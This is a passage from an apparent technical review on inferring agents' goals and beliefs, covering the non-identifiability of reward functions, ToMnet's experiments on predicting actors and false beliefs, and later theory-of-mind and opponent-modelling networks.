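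| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed reflex |
| 1 for whatever action the actor in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever action the actor in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the agent in more environments does not help to choose between these pairs. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R, whatever the board looks like. If someone swaps the toys or builds a wall, all five pairs still predict the same move as each other.

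Simplicity does not single out the rational ball-seeker as the best explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program also yields the policy once the planner is applied to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The reflex with zero reward consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. The anti-rational pair needs only two more minus signs than the rational one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not single out the true pair either.

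They also argue that the pair we would accept as a true description of a human being is far from the simplest. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

The result is compatible with the compression argument that one planner that takes the target as an input is much shorter than a table of reactions. The shortest program that predicts a ball-seeker may well contain such a planner. But one can still call the whole program, target included, a reflex and set the reward to zero. A preference for simplicity favours the short program, but it does not determine which part of that program is the actor's goal.

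All five pairs are equally good for predicting the actor, but the choice between them matters greatly for helping it. A helper who has settled on the anti-rational pair will try to keep the ball away from an actor that wants it.

### Assumptions and tests that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree about what someone else wants, and in their view this shows that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are likely. Noisy rationality with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the anti-rational actor, for whom β would be negative, and the reflex with zero reward, since a noisily rational actor with nothing to gain would move at random.

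Such an assumption does not have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate consider actors that take every action occasionally and the best action most often. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies for these actors, even if their mistakes follow a different formula from the one assumed. But a slightly wrong discount factor, or a small error about the rules of movement, can lead to a very inaccurate reward function. Assuming that the actor is perfectly optimal leaves no room for error.

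Once the observer has assumed some form of rationality, varying what the actor can do becomes useful. If someone fixes the lever so that it always delivers the ball, an actor that wants the bear will stop pulling it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal actor under all possible rules of movement can resolve the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, apart from their scale and zero point. (This does not extend to shaped rewards that depend on the next state, like the bonus for steps towards the ball, because their extra terms cancel under any rules of movement.)

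Changing what an actor knows can help show which of two goals it has when both would lead it to the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is rational under either, given what she believes. If she could see that Bob had four tens, she would fold to save her money or call to let him win, depending on her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that drawing conclusions from tests like this already requires many assumptions about how Alice thinks.

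They also consider looking at how Alice decides. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would reveal what she wants only if the variable named "chance of winning" stands for that. The variables in a brain or a trained neural network have no names, so researchers have to establish what each one stands for.

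### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as known and infers only the reward. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) lets the observer choose which goal and which beliefs about the environment to attribute to an actor. The observer represents the beliefs as an imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one, and the goal as a success signal that can occur in the imagined environment. The observer may adopt this interpretation if the actor's policy maximises the probability that the signal occurs at least once in the imagined environment.

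An actor that walks left wherever the toys are may want the ball and believe it is always on the left, or want the bear and believe the same about the bear. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation that pairs a goal with beliefs in this way. Some of these interpretations are trivial. For example, if the actor's behaviour makes no difference to success in the imagined environment, every policy is optimal.

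A policy that never randomises also has an interpretation under which it is the only optimal policy, namely that the actor believes any departure from it would make success impossible. A policy that randomises has no such interpretation, because whenever it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the technical companion paper, questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do with their distinction between agents and devices.

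Even a single action can have more than one explanation. Suppose an actor needs to succeed only once. Its first action has a 90% chance of succeeding and leading to room X; otherwise it fails and leads to room Y. The actor cannot tell the rooms apart, and each requires a different action for success. Its best choice is the action that works in Y, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded. An observer could infer that the actor believes it is in Y, or equally that it thinks it is probably in X but has nothing more to gain there.

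McGregor and colleagues present the variety of readings as a strength of their framework, since an observer also chooses to adopt Dennett's intentional stance. But they acknowledge that Dennett thought the stance much more useful for some systems than for others, while their framework has no way to rank one reading above another. They doubt that it is ever helpful to explain an actor's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that accounting for limited memory and computing power would help to pick out better readings.

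Examining an actor's internal states rules out more interpretations of its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. When the machine receives an input, the belief assigned to its new state must follow from the old belief by Bayes' rule, and its actions must be optimal given its beliefs and an assigned goal. Many assignments fail this test, but those that pass only have to be consistent, and the beliefs they attribute to the machine may be false.

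### A goal variable that works may not hold the true goal

A predictor can therefore have a goal variable that gives perfect predictions without representing the actor's true goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates an expert's reward function from demonstrations and produces a policy. The estimate may never match the true reward function, but the policy scores almost as well on that function as the expert does. Skalse and Abate point out that this is enough for imitation but not for finding out what someone wants.

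An experiment can detect the mismatch only if it includes boards on which the variable gives wrong predictions. Swapping the toys exposes a variable that stands for "left". A variable that stands for a shaped version of the actor's reward predicts correctly on every board, so no test of accuracy can distinguish it from one that stands for the reward itself. Nor can such a test determine whether a variable stands for the object a rational actor wants or the object an anti-rational actor wants to avoid. Under both descriptions, it tracks what the actor pursues and is a goal variable.

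When several reward functions produce the same behaviour, it is better to train a probe on a label that is the same for all of them than on the reward function the designer gave an artificial actor. Such labels include which of two equally distant objects the actor chooses, and how many extra steps it will walk to get its favourite. Under noisy rationality, behaviour depends only on the product of the reward and β, so an actor with a reward of 1 and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with a reward of 2 and β = 1. A probe for the size of the reward would fail on these actors even if the network represented goals as well as any observer can, so its failure would not be evidence against a goal variable.

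A successful probe can also mislead. If the only toys are a ball and a bear, the labels "wants the ball" and "avoids the bear" divide the actors into the same two groups, so a probe trained on one label is also a probe for the other. Adding a third object, such as a cup, separates the two labels. An actor that wants the ball will choose it over the cup, while an actor that only avoids the bear will have no preference between the ball and the cup. If the researcher includes both sorts of actor, the probe's outputs will show which distinction it detects.

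Labels for beliefs require similar care. When every actor sees the whole board, its belief about the ball's location is always correct, so a probe for the belief may only be detecting the ball's position. Researchers need to include false-belief tests to separate the two.

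## ToMnet: experiments with a network that watches and predicts

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet, an observer network, only to predict the behavior of artificial agents. Unlike Bayesian inverse planning, ToMnet has no built-in planner and no list of possible goals. Because the researchers had chosen each agent's goals, they could compare those goals with what the network stored about the agent.

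### Three networks and three predictions

ToMnet makes predictions about one actor at a time. It receives recordings of the actor's past episodes in other mazes, the current episode so far and the present state of the maze, but not the actor's reward function, policy or identity. The mazes are 11 × 11 grids, and the actor can move up, down, left or right or stay still.

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. The character net turns each past episode into a short vector and adds these vectors to form the character embedding:

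e_char = Σ_j f(past episode j).

The mental-state net reads the current episode together with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(current episode up to step t − 1, e_char).

The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state xₜ, and gives each action a a probability:

π̂(a | xₜ, e_char, e_mental).

The functions f and g are neural networks trained together with the prediction net. Their names reflect the designers' intentions, but training does not require the character net to store character or the mental-state net to store beliefs.

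All three networks use the same weights for every actor, so the weights can hold only what actors have in common, and any differences between actors must be in the embeddings. If ToMnet contains a shared planner of the kind the compression argument describes, the planner must be in the weights and its goal variable in an embedding.

ToMnet predicts the actor's next action, the objects it will have taken by the end of the episode, and its successor representation. This last is a map of where the actor will spend its time from now on, with the near future counting more. For a cell s and a discount factor γ,

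SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_k γᵏ · I(the actor is in s after k more steps).

Here I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the values for all cells add up to one. If an actor in cell A walks to B and then to C, where the episode ends, γ = 0.5 gives the three cells 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, while γ = 0.99 gives each about a third. ToMnet predicts maps for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, with the lowest value emphasising the next few steps and the highest covering the whole route.

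The training loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability ToMnet gave to what the actor then did (averaged over cells for the maps), and the three kinds of prediction count equally. In all but the first experiment, training ran for two million batches of 16 samples. Julian Jara-Ettinger has pointed out that ToMnet needed these 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old (reported in Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*). An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

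### Random actors

The actors in the first experiment had no goals. Each ignored the board and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they tend to be. With α = 0.01, an actor takes the same action nearly every time, and with α = 3 it varies its actions. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for each value of α, using 1,000 actors, and showed it between zero and ten single moves by an actor before having it predict the next one.

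For these actors, the earlier estimate from counting moves, (nᵢ + 1)/(N + 4), becomes (nᵢ + α)/(N + 5α). After one step left, the estimated probability of another step left is 0.96 in the population with α = 0.01 but only 0.25 in the one with α = 3. ToMnet's predictions came close to these ideal values. A ToMnet trained on a mixture of the two populations also learned to allow for both kinds of actor. When the researchers tested a network on a population it had not trained on, its predictions got worse because it still predicted as if the actors came from its training population.

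They limited the character embedding to two numbers so that they could plot it. An actor's position in the plot depended on which action it had taken most often and how many times. The embedding was a count of the actor's moves, which is the sufficient statistic for such actors.

### Actors that plan for reward

The next actors pursued goals in mazes that each had up to four walls and four objects of different colours in random places. Taking any object ended the episode, and each actor's reward function gave nearly all the reward for taking the object of one colour. Actors lost 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall, and they planned the best possible routes.

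After watching an actor for one episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the actor did there. In a harder version, it saw only one move from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as it saw more moves. Even with no past moves, it did better than chance, because all these actors share some behavior, such as moving out of corners. In one maze, an actor that started inside a walled-off area could reach only the blue object. ToMnet predicted that an actor that preferred pink would take the blue object if it started there. This is the right choice for the actor because taking the object ends the episode, and the actor receives a penalty for each move until then.

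ToMnet's two-number character embeddings grouped actors by favourite colour. The groups appeared even when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network to predict only an actor's next action. They therefore did not depend on training it to predict which object the actor would take, a task close to predicting the actor's goal.

Because the objects were placed at random, the embedding could not have been a record of directions. ToMnet also could not have memorised a move for every situation, because four objects and an actor can occupy the board in 121 × 120 × 119 × 118 × 117, or about 24 billion, ways even without walls. That is roughly 750 times the number of training samples. The goals and layouts varied and the actors planned well, so the experiment met all three conditions of the compression argument. If training ever makes an observer network develop a goal variable, it should do so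 here.

However, the groups are weak evidence, because the favourite colour was almost the only difference between these actors, so any embedding that helped to predict them had to sort them by colour. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, trained a simplified network of the same type on simulated cars, which have no goals. The network learned to predict the movements of 42 cars on a racetrack from their throttle, brakes and steering, and then predicted those of 12 unfamiliar cars almost as accurately. In a plot of its embeddings, off-road vehicles formed one tight cluster and track cars another, probably because of their weight. Readable groups in an embedding therefore reflect whatever differences help prediction, whether in weight or in goals.

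A network could also use the favourite colour without planning, by predicting moves with the rule "step towards the pink object, and if a wall is in the way, go along it". It would need "pink" in its embedding and would predict most moves correctly in mazes with so few walls. The prediction for the enclosed actor counts against the simplest version of this rule, since the pink object was still on the board. But a network can learn to recognise enclosed actors as a separate case, and the test mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes. Scoring long detours separately would have been a better test of whether ToMnet works out routes, but Rabinowitz and colleagues did not do this.

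The researchers then made a fifth of the actors greedy by raising the penalty for each step to 0.5. For a greedy actor, a favourite object six steps away yields a net reward of 1 − 3 = −2, and a worthless object two steps away yields −1, so it takes the nearer one. An ordinary actor would get 0.94 and −0.02, so it would choose its favourite. ToMnet now had to infer from up to five episodes which object an actor preferred and whether it would walk farther to get it.

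If an actor passes a nearby object to reach a distant orange one, it must be an ordinary actor that likes orange. ToMnet predicted that such an actor would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. An actor that takes the nearest object is harder to classify. An ordinary actor's favourite is the nearest of the four objects a quarter of the time, so the odds that the actor is ordinary are 0.8 × 0.25 to 0.2 × 1, or even. After watching an actor take the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet made more cautious predictions, generally that the actor would take whatever was near.

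People judged the dots in the maze with the gap in much the same way. ToMnet may have had separate variables for the favourite colour and the penalty for each step. But with only two penalty levels, a single label with the values "goes to its colour" and "goes to the nearest" would have predicted the actors' moves equally well. Actors with a penalty in between, say 0.1 per step, would walk a few extra cells for their favourite colour and no further. If ToMnet predicted how far these actors would go without having trained on them, two stored routines could not explain its predictions.

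### Actors trained by deep learning

Planners that never make a mistake are easy to model, so Rabinowitz and colleagues turned to actors that were neural networks themselves. These had learned by reinforcement learning to step on a marked subgoal first and then take their favourite object, for a reward of 1 each. Any other object ended the episode for nothing. There were three species:

- Blind actors received only their own last action and reward, but they had a memory.
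- Sighted actors without memory saw the 5 × 5 window of cells around them and reacted only to that.
- Sighted actors with memory saw the same window and could remember what they had passed.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 actors, 40 of each species, and tested it on 120 others. The table gives its average penalties on the test actors, and lower penalties are better. A predictor that gave all five actions the same probability would have a penalty of ln 5, or about 1.61, for predicting the next action.

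| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects taken |
|---|---|---|
| No character or mental-state net | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |

For the shuffled versions, the researchers swapped embeddings among the actors in a batch, so ToMnet predicted each actor using another actor's embedding. With the wrong character embedding, it did worse than uniform guessing. Shuffling therefore shows that the character embedding affects the prediction net's output, but not that it contains a goal variable. If it does, giving a pink-seeker the embedding of a blue-seeker should produce exactly the right predictions for a blue-seeker in the same place. The average penalties do not show whether this happened.

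An embedding of two numbers was too small for these actors. With eight, ToMnet predicted well, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found it difficult to make out any structure in the embeddings. They then added an information bottleneck, which charges the network for what it stores. Instead of an exact vector, the character net now produces a normal distribution q over vectors, and the training penalty includes the term

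β · D_KL(q ‖ p),

where p is a standard normal distribution, the same for all actors, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far q departs from it. They raised β from 0 to 0.01 during training.

Four of the eight numbers then carried no information. Of the other four, two separated the three species and two separated the favourite objects.

The network already predicted the actors well when no one could yet read a goal from it, so accurate prediction does not require a readable goal. The goal may still have been present, because the researchers looked for structure in plots and did not train a probe, which might have found the favourite colour in the original embedding too. The effect of the bottleneck is also not strong evidence for the compression argument, because the bottleneck penalises information in the embeddings and not the size of the rule that uses it.

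Two features of the population made a clear result more likely. First, the 120 training actors were 30 trained networks in four versions each. The researchers turned an actor that preferred blue into one that preferred pink by swapping the two colours in its input, so these versions differed only in their goals, which is rarely true of people or animals. Second, the test actors, though new, belonged to the same species as the training actors, had the same kind of training and moved in the same kind of maze.

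The embeddings of blind actors contained no favourite object, even though their reward functions specified one, because an actor that cannot see objects does not express a preference in its behaviour. This is what one would expect of a network that stores whatever helps to predict an actor, regardless of the actor's reward function.

The bottleneck also revealed a distinction that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. The embeddings of sighted actors without memory fell into two clusters. When the researchers set the character embedding to the centre of one cluster, ToMnet predicted that the actor would follow the walls anticlockwise, and when they set it to the centre of the other, ToMnet predicted clockwise movement. Changing the embedding thus had a specific, interpretable effect on which habit ToMnet predicted. The embedding could represent both this habit and the actor's favourite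 object.

### Swapping objects out of sight

To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues added a 10% chance that the four objects would swap positions at random when an actor stepped on the subgoal. An actor with a 5 × 5 window noticed a change only if it happened within two cells of it. Otherwise it carried on as before, and corrected its course when it found its favourite object gone.

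ToMnet was trained on 40 sighted actors with memory and tested on 40 others. In a scene modelled on the Sally-Anne story, an actor that preferred blue saw the blue object on its left, walked away from it to the subgoal, and would then normally turn back. The actor's probability of turning back fell sharply if the objects swapped within two cells of it, but did not change if they swapped further away. ToMnet, which received the whole board including every swap, predicted the same pattern.

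A goal variable without a belief variable cannot explain this result, but a simple distance rule can. Under that rule, changes far from an actor do not affect its next move. Each actor saw every cell in a square around it and nothing beyond, so the rule and a belief variable make the same prediction in every one of these mazes.

The researchers also compared predictions with and without a swap in randomly generated mazes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The actors' own policies changed when the swap was up to two cells away and hardly at all beyond that. The change ToMnet predicted faded gradually with distance and did not stop at the edge of the window. All the actors in this version had the same window, so uncertainty about how far an actor could see should not have caused the fade. The gradual fade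 suggests that ToMnet learned a rule about distance, or at best a blurred estimate of what the actor sees.

In another version, the actors' windows ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and ToMnet could infer an actor's window size only from its past behaviour. It correctly predicted that actors with larger windows would react to more distant swaps. No single distance rule could produce the right predictions for every actor, but ToMnet could have stored a different distance for each one, such as "this actor reacts to changes up to four cells away". Such a rule describes how the actor responds without representing where the actor thinks the object is.

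The best evidence for something like a belief variable comes from a ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training. Its predictions in the random mazes followed much the same curves, although it could not have learned from examples that distant swaps leave the next move unchanged. The theorem on causal states does not determine its predictions after a swap either, because swaps had probability zero in its training data. ToMnet must have carried over something it learned from ordinary episodes, in which an actor goes back to a favourite object it has passed but does not head for one it has yet to find. To predict both behaviours, a network has to take account of what the actor has seen.

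Even so, these curves measure only how much a prediction changes when the objects swap, not whether the network still predicts that the actor will go to the old location. A network that gives little weight to distant cells whenever it predicts a single step would produce similar curves. ToMnet also correctly predicted that swaps out of an actor's sight would change the actor's route later. This is consistent with the actor discovering its mistake, but also with a rule that distant changes matter only after a delay.

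Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin tried to settle the question with their own version, ToMnet-N, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). ToMnet-N also passed a false-belief test. They attribute its success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which was false-belief scenarios, and not to inferring mental states. They may be right about ToMnet-N, but their short paper has no control experiment that would rule out mental-state inference, and the original ToMnet did well without training on any such scenarios.

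A better test would separate distance from visibility, for example by using actors that see only what is in front of them. An object could then move just behind an actor without the actor noticing. A network that relies on distance would predict a reaction, while one that tracks the actor's belief would not.

### Predicting the beliefs that actors report

So far, ToMnet had predicted only what actors would do. To get statements about beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the actors an extra output that estimated where each object was, assigning a probability to each of the 121 cells and to the object being gone. They trained ToMnet to predict these reports too. In the test, it saw only the actors' movements, and it correctly predicted that actors with small windows would be more likely to report outdated locations, though the boundary was again gradual.

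With an information bottleneck, the character embedding separated actors by window size and favourite object. It clearly distinguished blind actors and those with 3 × 3 windows, but did not clearly separate actors with 7 × 7 windows from those with 9 × 9 windows, because the two groups behave almost alike.

This looks like a belief variable, since it concerns a location and can be wrong about the world in the same way as the actor. But the actors' reports did not influence their actions. An actor's report and its next move were separate outputs of the same internal state, so ToMnet was learning to predict a second kind of behaviour. ToMnet likewise predicted the belief and the next action as separate outputs of shared layers. Nobody changed the predicted belief to see whether the predicted action would change too. In this design, the action could have changed only if the intervention had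 been made earlier, in the shared layers.

The method also requires actors that supply their beliefs as training labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably won't scale to the real world, where people reveal much less about what they think and nobody could predict another person's beliefs about everything. Their observer also had the advantage of seeing the whole board, so it never had to infer information that only an actor had.

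### Later observer networks

Several research groups have since changed ToMnet's design, but most still measure prediction accuracy. None of the observer networks below was tested on cases where an actor's goal and its habits would lead to different actions. Other researchers have tested networks like ToMnet on such cases, using tasks from infant research.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, changed how the character embedding affects the prediction. Their network, Trait-ToM, does not pass the embedding to the prediction net as one more input. It uses the embedding to generate some of that net's weights, called fast weights because they change with every actor. The final stage of the prediction is

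h = σ(W₁ · f(state, e_mental) + b₁), output = W₂h + b₂,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the character embedding determines W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. An actor's character can thus alter the rule that turns a situation into a prediction. In principle this makes it easier to store a separate routine for each type of actor, which is the opposite of one planner with a goal as its input.

The actors had to fetch a key and go to a door of their favourite colour. For actors that searched systematically, Trait-ToM predicted the current intention (to find an object, go to it or pick it up) with 82.1% accuracy, against 75.9% for ToMnet. It predicted their next action with 60.5% accuracy, against 59.6% for ToMnet. But both networks received the actors' preferences and intentions as labels during training. Their success in predicting these labels, like a successful probe, does not show whether their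 action predictions depended on the same information.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the predictions to help an actor with a false belief about the position of a door. In one version, an assistant took the predicted goal, worked out the best action for it and stepped in if the actor seemed about to do something else. Actors with this help reached their goals more often than actors on their own, and more often when the predictions came from Trait-ToM than from ToMnet. A wrong goal would lead to the wrong help, because the assistant uses the predicted goal to choose actions. However, it does so with a planner that the researchers supplied separately from the prediction network.

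*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes ToMMY, a second network from the same group, which has an episodic memory. ToMnet compresses an actor's whole past into one vector, so it tends to lose details from long ago. ToMMY stores past moments separately. It picks the ten moments of the current episode most similar to the present and uses them to look up related moments in the past.

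Its false-belief task is more demanding than ToMnet's. An actor starts in a room with keys, crosses a second room, and in a third finds a box whose colour indicates which key to fetch. While the actor is away, the keys may change places. The observer sees only the room the actor is in, so it has to remember the box and the original positions of the keys. The actor's earlier episodes contain no information about which key it will want, so a habit of going to a particular colour cannot explain a correct prediction, although a rule such as "go to where the key of that colour was" still can.

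ToMMY predicted the actors' successor representations more accurately than ToMnet did. Its memory also gave high weight to the moments in the key room and the box room, where the relevant information was. But the reported score is the average distance between predicted and actual maps, so it does not separate errors about the goal from errors about the belief or the route. These actors saw only a square in front of them, so the researchers could have separated distance from visibility by moving a key just behind an actor. Instead, they moved the keys while the actor was in another room, so the keys were again both distant and out of sight.

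Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, tested whether learning to predict beliefs helps a network to predict intentions. They took the belief labels from the observer's own beliefs, recorded while it performed similar tasks, so other actors did not have to report theirs. The largest overall gain came with training data from 25 maps, where the network that also learned beliefs identified an actor's target 69.5% of the time, against 67.6% for one that did not. When the actor could not yet see its target, the gain reached about seven points, from 51.1% to 58.2%, with 15 maps.

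The larger gain fits the idea that the network used beliefs to predict intentions, because beliefs matter most when the target is out of sight. But the gain shrank with more data, and Bianco and colleagues suggest another cause. Learning a second, related task can keep a network from memorising its examples, even if it never uses its answer to the second task to solve the first. Their design did not make the predicted target depend on the predicted belief.

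Larger environments have not made the embeddings easier to interpret. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) arranged hidden variables in three levels, inspired by beliefs, desires and intentions. The model predicted movements better on a campus map with 3,185 locations, but they report that its variables lack any explicit connection to actual mental states. Their later model, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), has explicit channels for beliefs and desires, with labels for both.

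One rival method deliberately leaves out goals and beliefs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs, such as "patrol the border", that might explain an actor's moves. Their system weighted each program by how well it fitted the observations. It predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than rival methods, including a recurrent network in the style of ToMnet and a system that infers goals and beliefs. It also predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did.

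In one of the two test environments, most of the comparison involved ten types of artificial actor that the researchers had written as simple programs, which suits a method that searches for programs. Some of these actors used a standard route-finding algorithm to collect, for example, all the green blocks. To predict such an actor in any maze, a program has to include "green" as a target and a way to find a route to it, even if its author calls the program a script.

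## Agents that model their co-players while playing

Unlike ToMnet, a player learns from reward, and sometimes it doesn't need a model of its co-players. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) point out in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a player can treat a co-player with a fixed policy as part of the environment. Standard Q-learning, which learns the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s from experience, then finds a good reply without a separate model. Finding a good reply is harder when co-players vary from game to game or change as they play, because the best move then depends on the co-player.

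Designers of opponent-modelling methods must choose what the player learns about its co-players. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists observations, actions, goals, beliefs, intentions and types among the options. Many methods predict the co-player's next action or its type, meaning which of several kinds of player it is. Others learn a latent strategy, a list of numbers without assigned meanings that summarises how the co-player plays. A few infer a goal, and only these are designed with a variable for the goal.

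### Opponent features in the value estimate

He and colleagues built the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON), in which one network processes the state of the game and another processes features of the opponent that the researchers chose by hand. In a soccer game on a 6 × 9 grid, these features described the opponent's behaviour, including how often it had approached or avoided the player, its latest move and how often the player had lost the ball to it.

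The simpler version of DRON joins the outputs of the two networks and computes Q from both. The other version has several "expert" networks, each with its own estimate Qᵢ, and uses the opponent features to set their weights:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

If one expert assigns an attack a value of 0.8 and another assigns it 0.2, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a combined value of 0.65. The experts and the weights learn only from reward, so they distinguish between opponents only where the difference affects the value of the player's own actions.

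The soccer opponent followed written rules and chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. A network trained only against defenders had an average reward of 0.504 against them but −0.272 against attackers. An ordinary Q-network trained against both scored 0.498 against defenders and 0.811 against attackers. The simpler DRON scored 0.493 and 0.875, and the second score is close to the 0.897 of a network trained only against attackers. He and colleagues also tried training DRON to predict the opponent's action or its mode. The simpler version's average reward rose slightly, from 0.660 to 0.672 with action prediction and 0.669 with mode prediction, but the version with experts did not improve.

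DRON also played quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word and can interrupt to answer it. With recorded human players as opponents, the version with experts earned 1.29 points per question, against 0.95 for an ordinary Q-network. The opponents were presumably all trying to win, so a goal variable would have had the same value for all of them. DRON instead needed information about each opponent's habits, specifically how early the opponent tended to answer and how often it was wrong.

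### Reconstructing what a co-player sees and does

Often a player cannot see everything its co-player does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this case called local information agent modelling (LIAM). A recurrent network, the encoder, reads the player's own observations and actions and produces an embedding zₜ at each step. From zₜ, a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct what the co-player observes, oₜ, and the action it takes, aₜ. The training loss at each step is

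(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p̂(aₜ),

where ôₜ is the reconstructed observation and p̂(aₜ) is the probability that the decoder gave to the action. The player's policy receives zₜ along with the player's own observation. The reward does not train the encoder, so zₜ contains whatever helps to reconstruct the co-player, useful or not. After training, the player no longer needs the decoder or any access to the co-player's observations.

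In one of the test games, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, not its own. They can exchange messages but start without a shared code. After ten steps, the decoder recovered both the player's colour and the co-player's action with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode the player was red, but by step 7 the decoder's reconstruction favoured blue, and the player set off towards the blue landmark. After a few more messages, the reconstruction changed to red and the player turned round.

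The embedding therefore holds information about what the co-player sees. This result is not yet evidence of a belief variable, because the co-player always saw the colour correctly, so an embedding that recorded only the colour itself would have produced the same result.

Papoudakis and colleagues found that LIAM got lower returns in this game when its decoder reconstructed only actions or only observations. They also compared it with a network that identifies which training policy the co-player is using. This network did almost as well as LIAM with ten policies, but much worse with 100. The 100 policies combined ten ways of sending messages with ten ways of moving. An identity label does not show that two co-players share a message code, whereas LIAM can represent the code separately from the movements. All these tests used co-players from the training set, and none measured whether the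 embedding represented a goal.

### Inferring a goal with the player's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the player an explicit estimate of its co-player's goal. Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), uses a single network f that takes the state and two goals and gives probabilities for the next action. To choose its own move, the player computes

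f(state from its own position, its own goal, estimated goal of the other).

To interpret the co-player's move, it uses the same network with the roles exchanged:

f(state from the other's position, estimated goal of the other, its own goal).

The player then adjusts the estimated goal, usually ten times per move, so that the action it just saw becomes more probable. The network's weights stay fixed during the game. If the player would step left when seeking orange coins but right when seeking cyan ones, a co-player's step to the left shifts the estimate towards orange. This resembles inverse planning, but uses the player's learned policy instead of a planner supplied by the researchers.

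The estimate is a goal variable by construction. The network combines it with the layout to predict the co-player's action, and the method works only if changing the estimate changes that prediction. The estimate's values have a definite meaning because the player learned to collect orange coins when "orange" was the input for the acting player's goal. However, the inference is reliable only if the co-player acts roughly as the player would with the same goal.

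Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with four other agents. One had no model of the other player, and another was given the other player's true goal. The remaining two learned to predict the other player's next action. One used its policy network to do this. The other, adapted from DRON, used a separate network and passed that network's hidden state to the policy.

| Game | Hidden goal | SOM compared with the agents not given the goal |
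|---|---|---|
| Coin (cooperative) | One of three colours | Highest reward; only SOM collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the useless colour |
| Recipe (competitive) | One of four recipes | Won about 75–80% of games, against 15–20% for its opponents |
| Door (cooperative) | One of five doors | Highest average success, but with a smaller lead over the action predictors |

In the Coin game, both players receive the square of the number of coins collected in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. If the players' colours are orange and cyan, collecting four of each earns 32, while collecting four orange, two cyan and two red earns only 16. The two action predictors were right about the partner's next move about half the time, compared with a fifth for random guessing among five actions. Yet they collected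 as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's colour. A player can know its partner's next step without knowing which nearby coins are worth taking.

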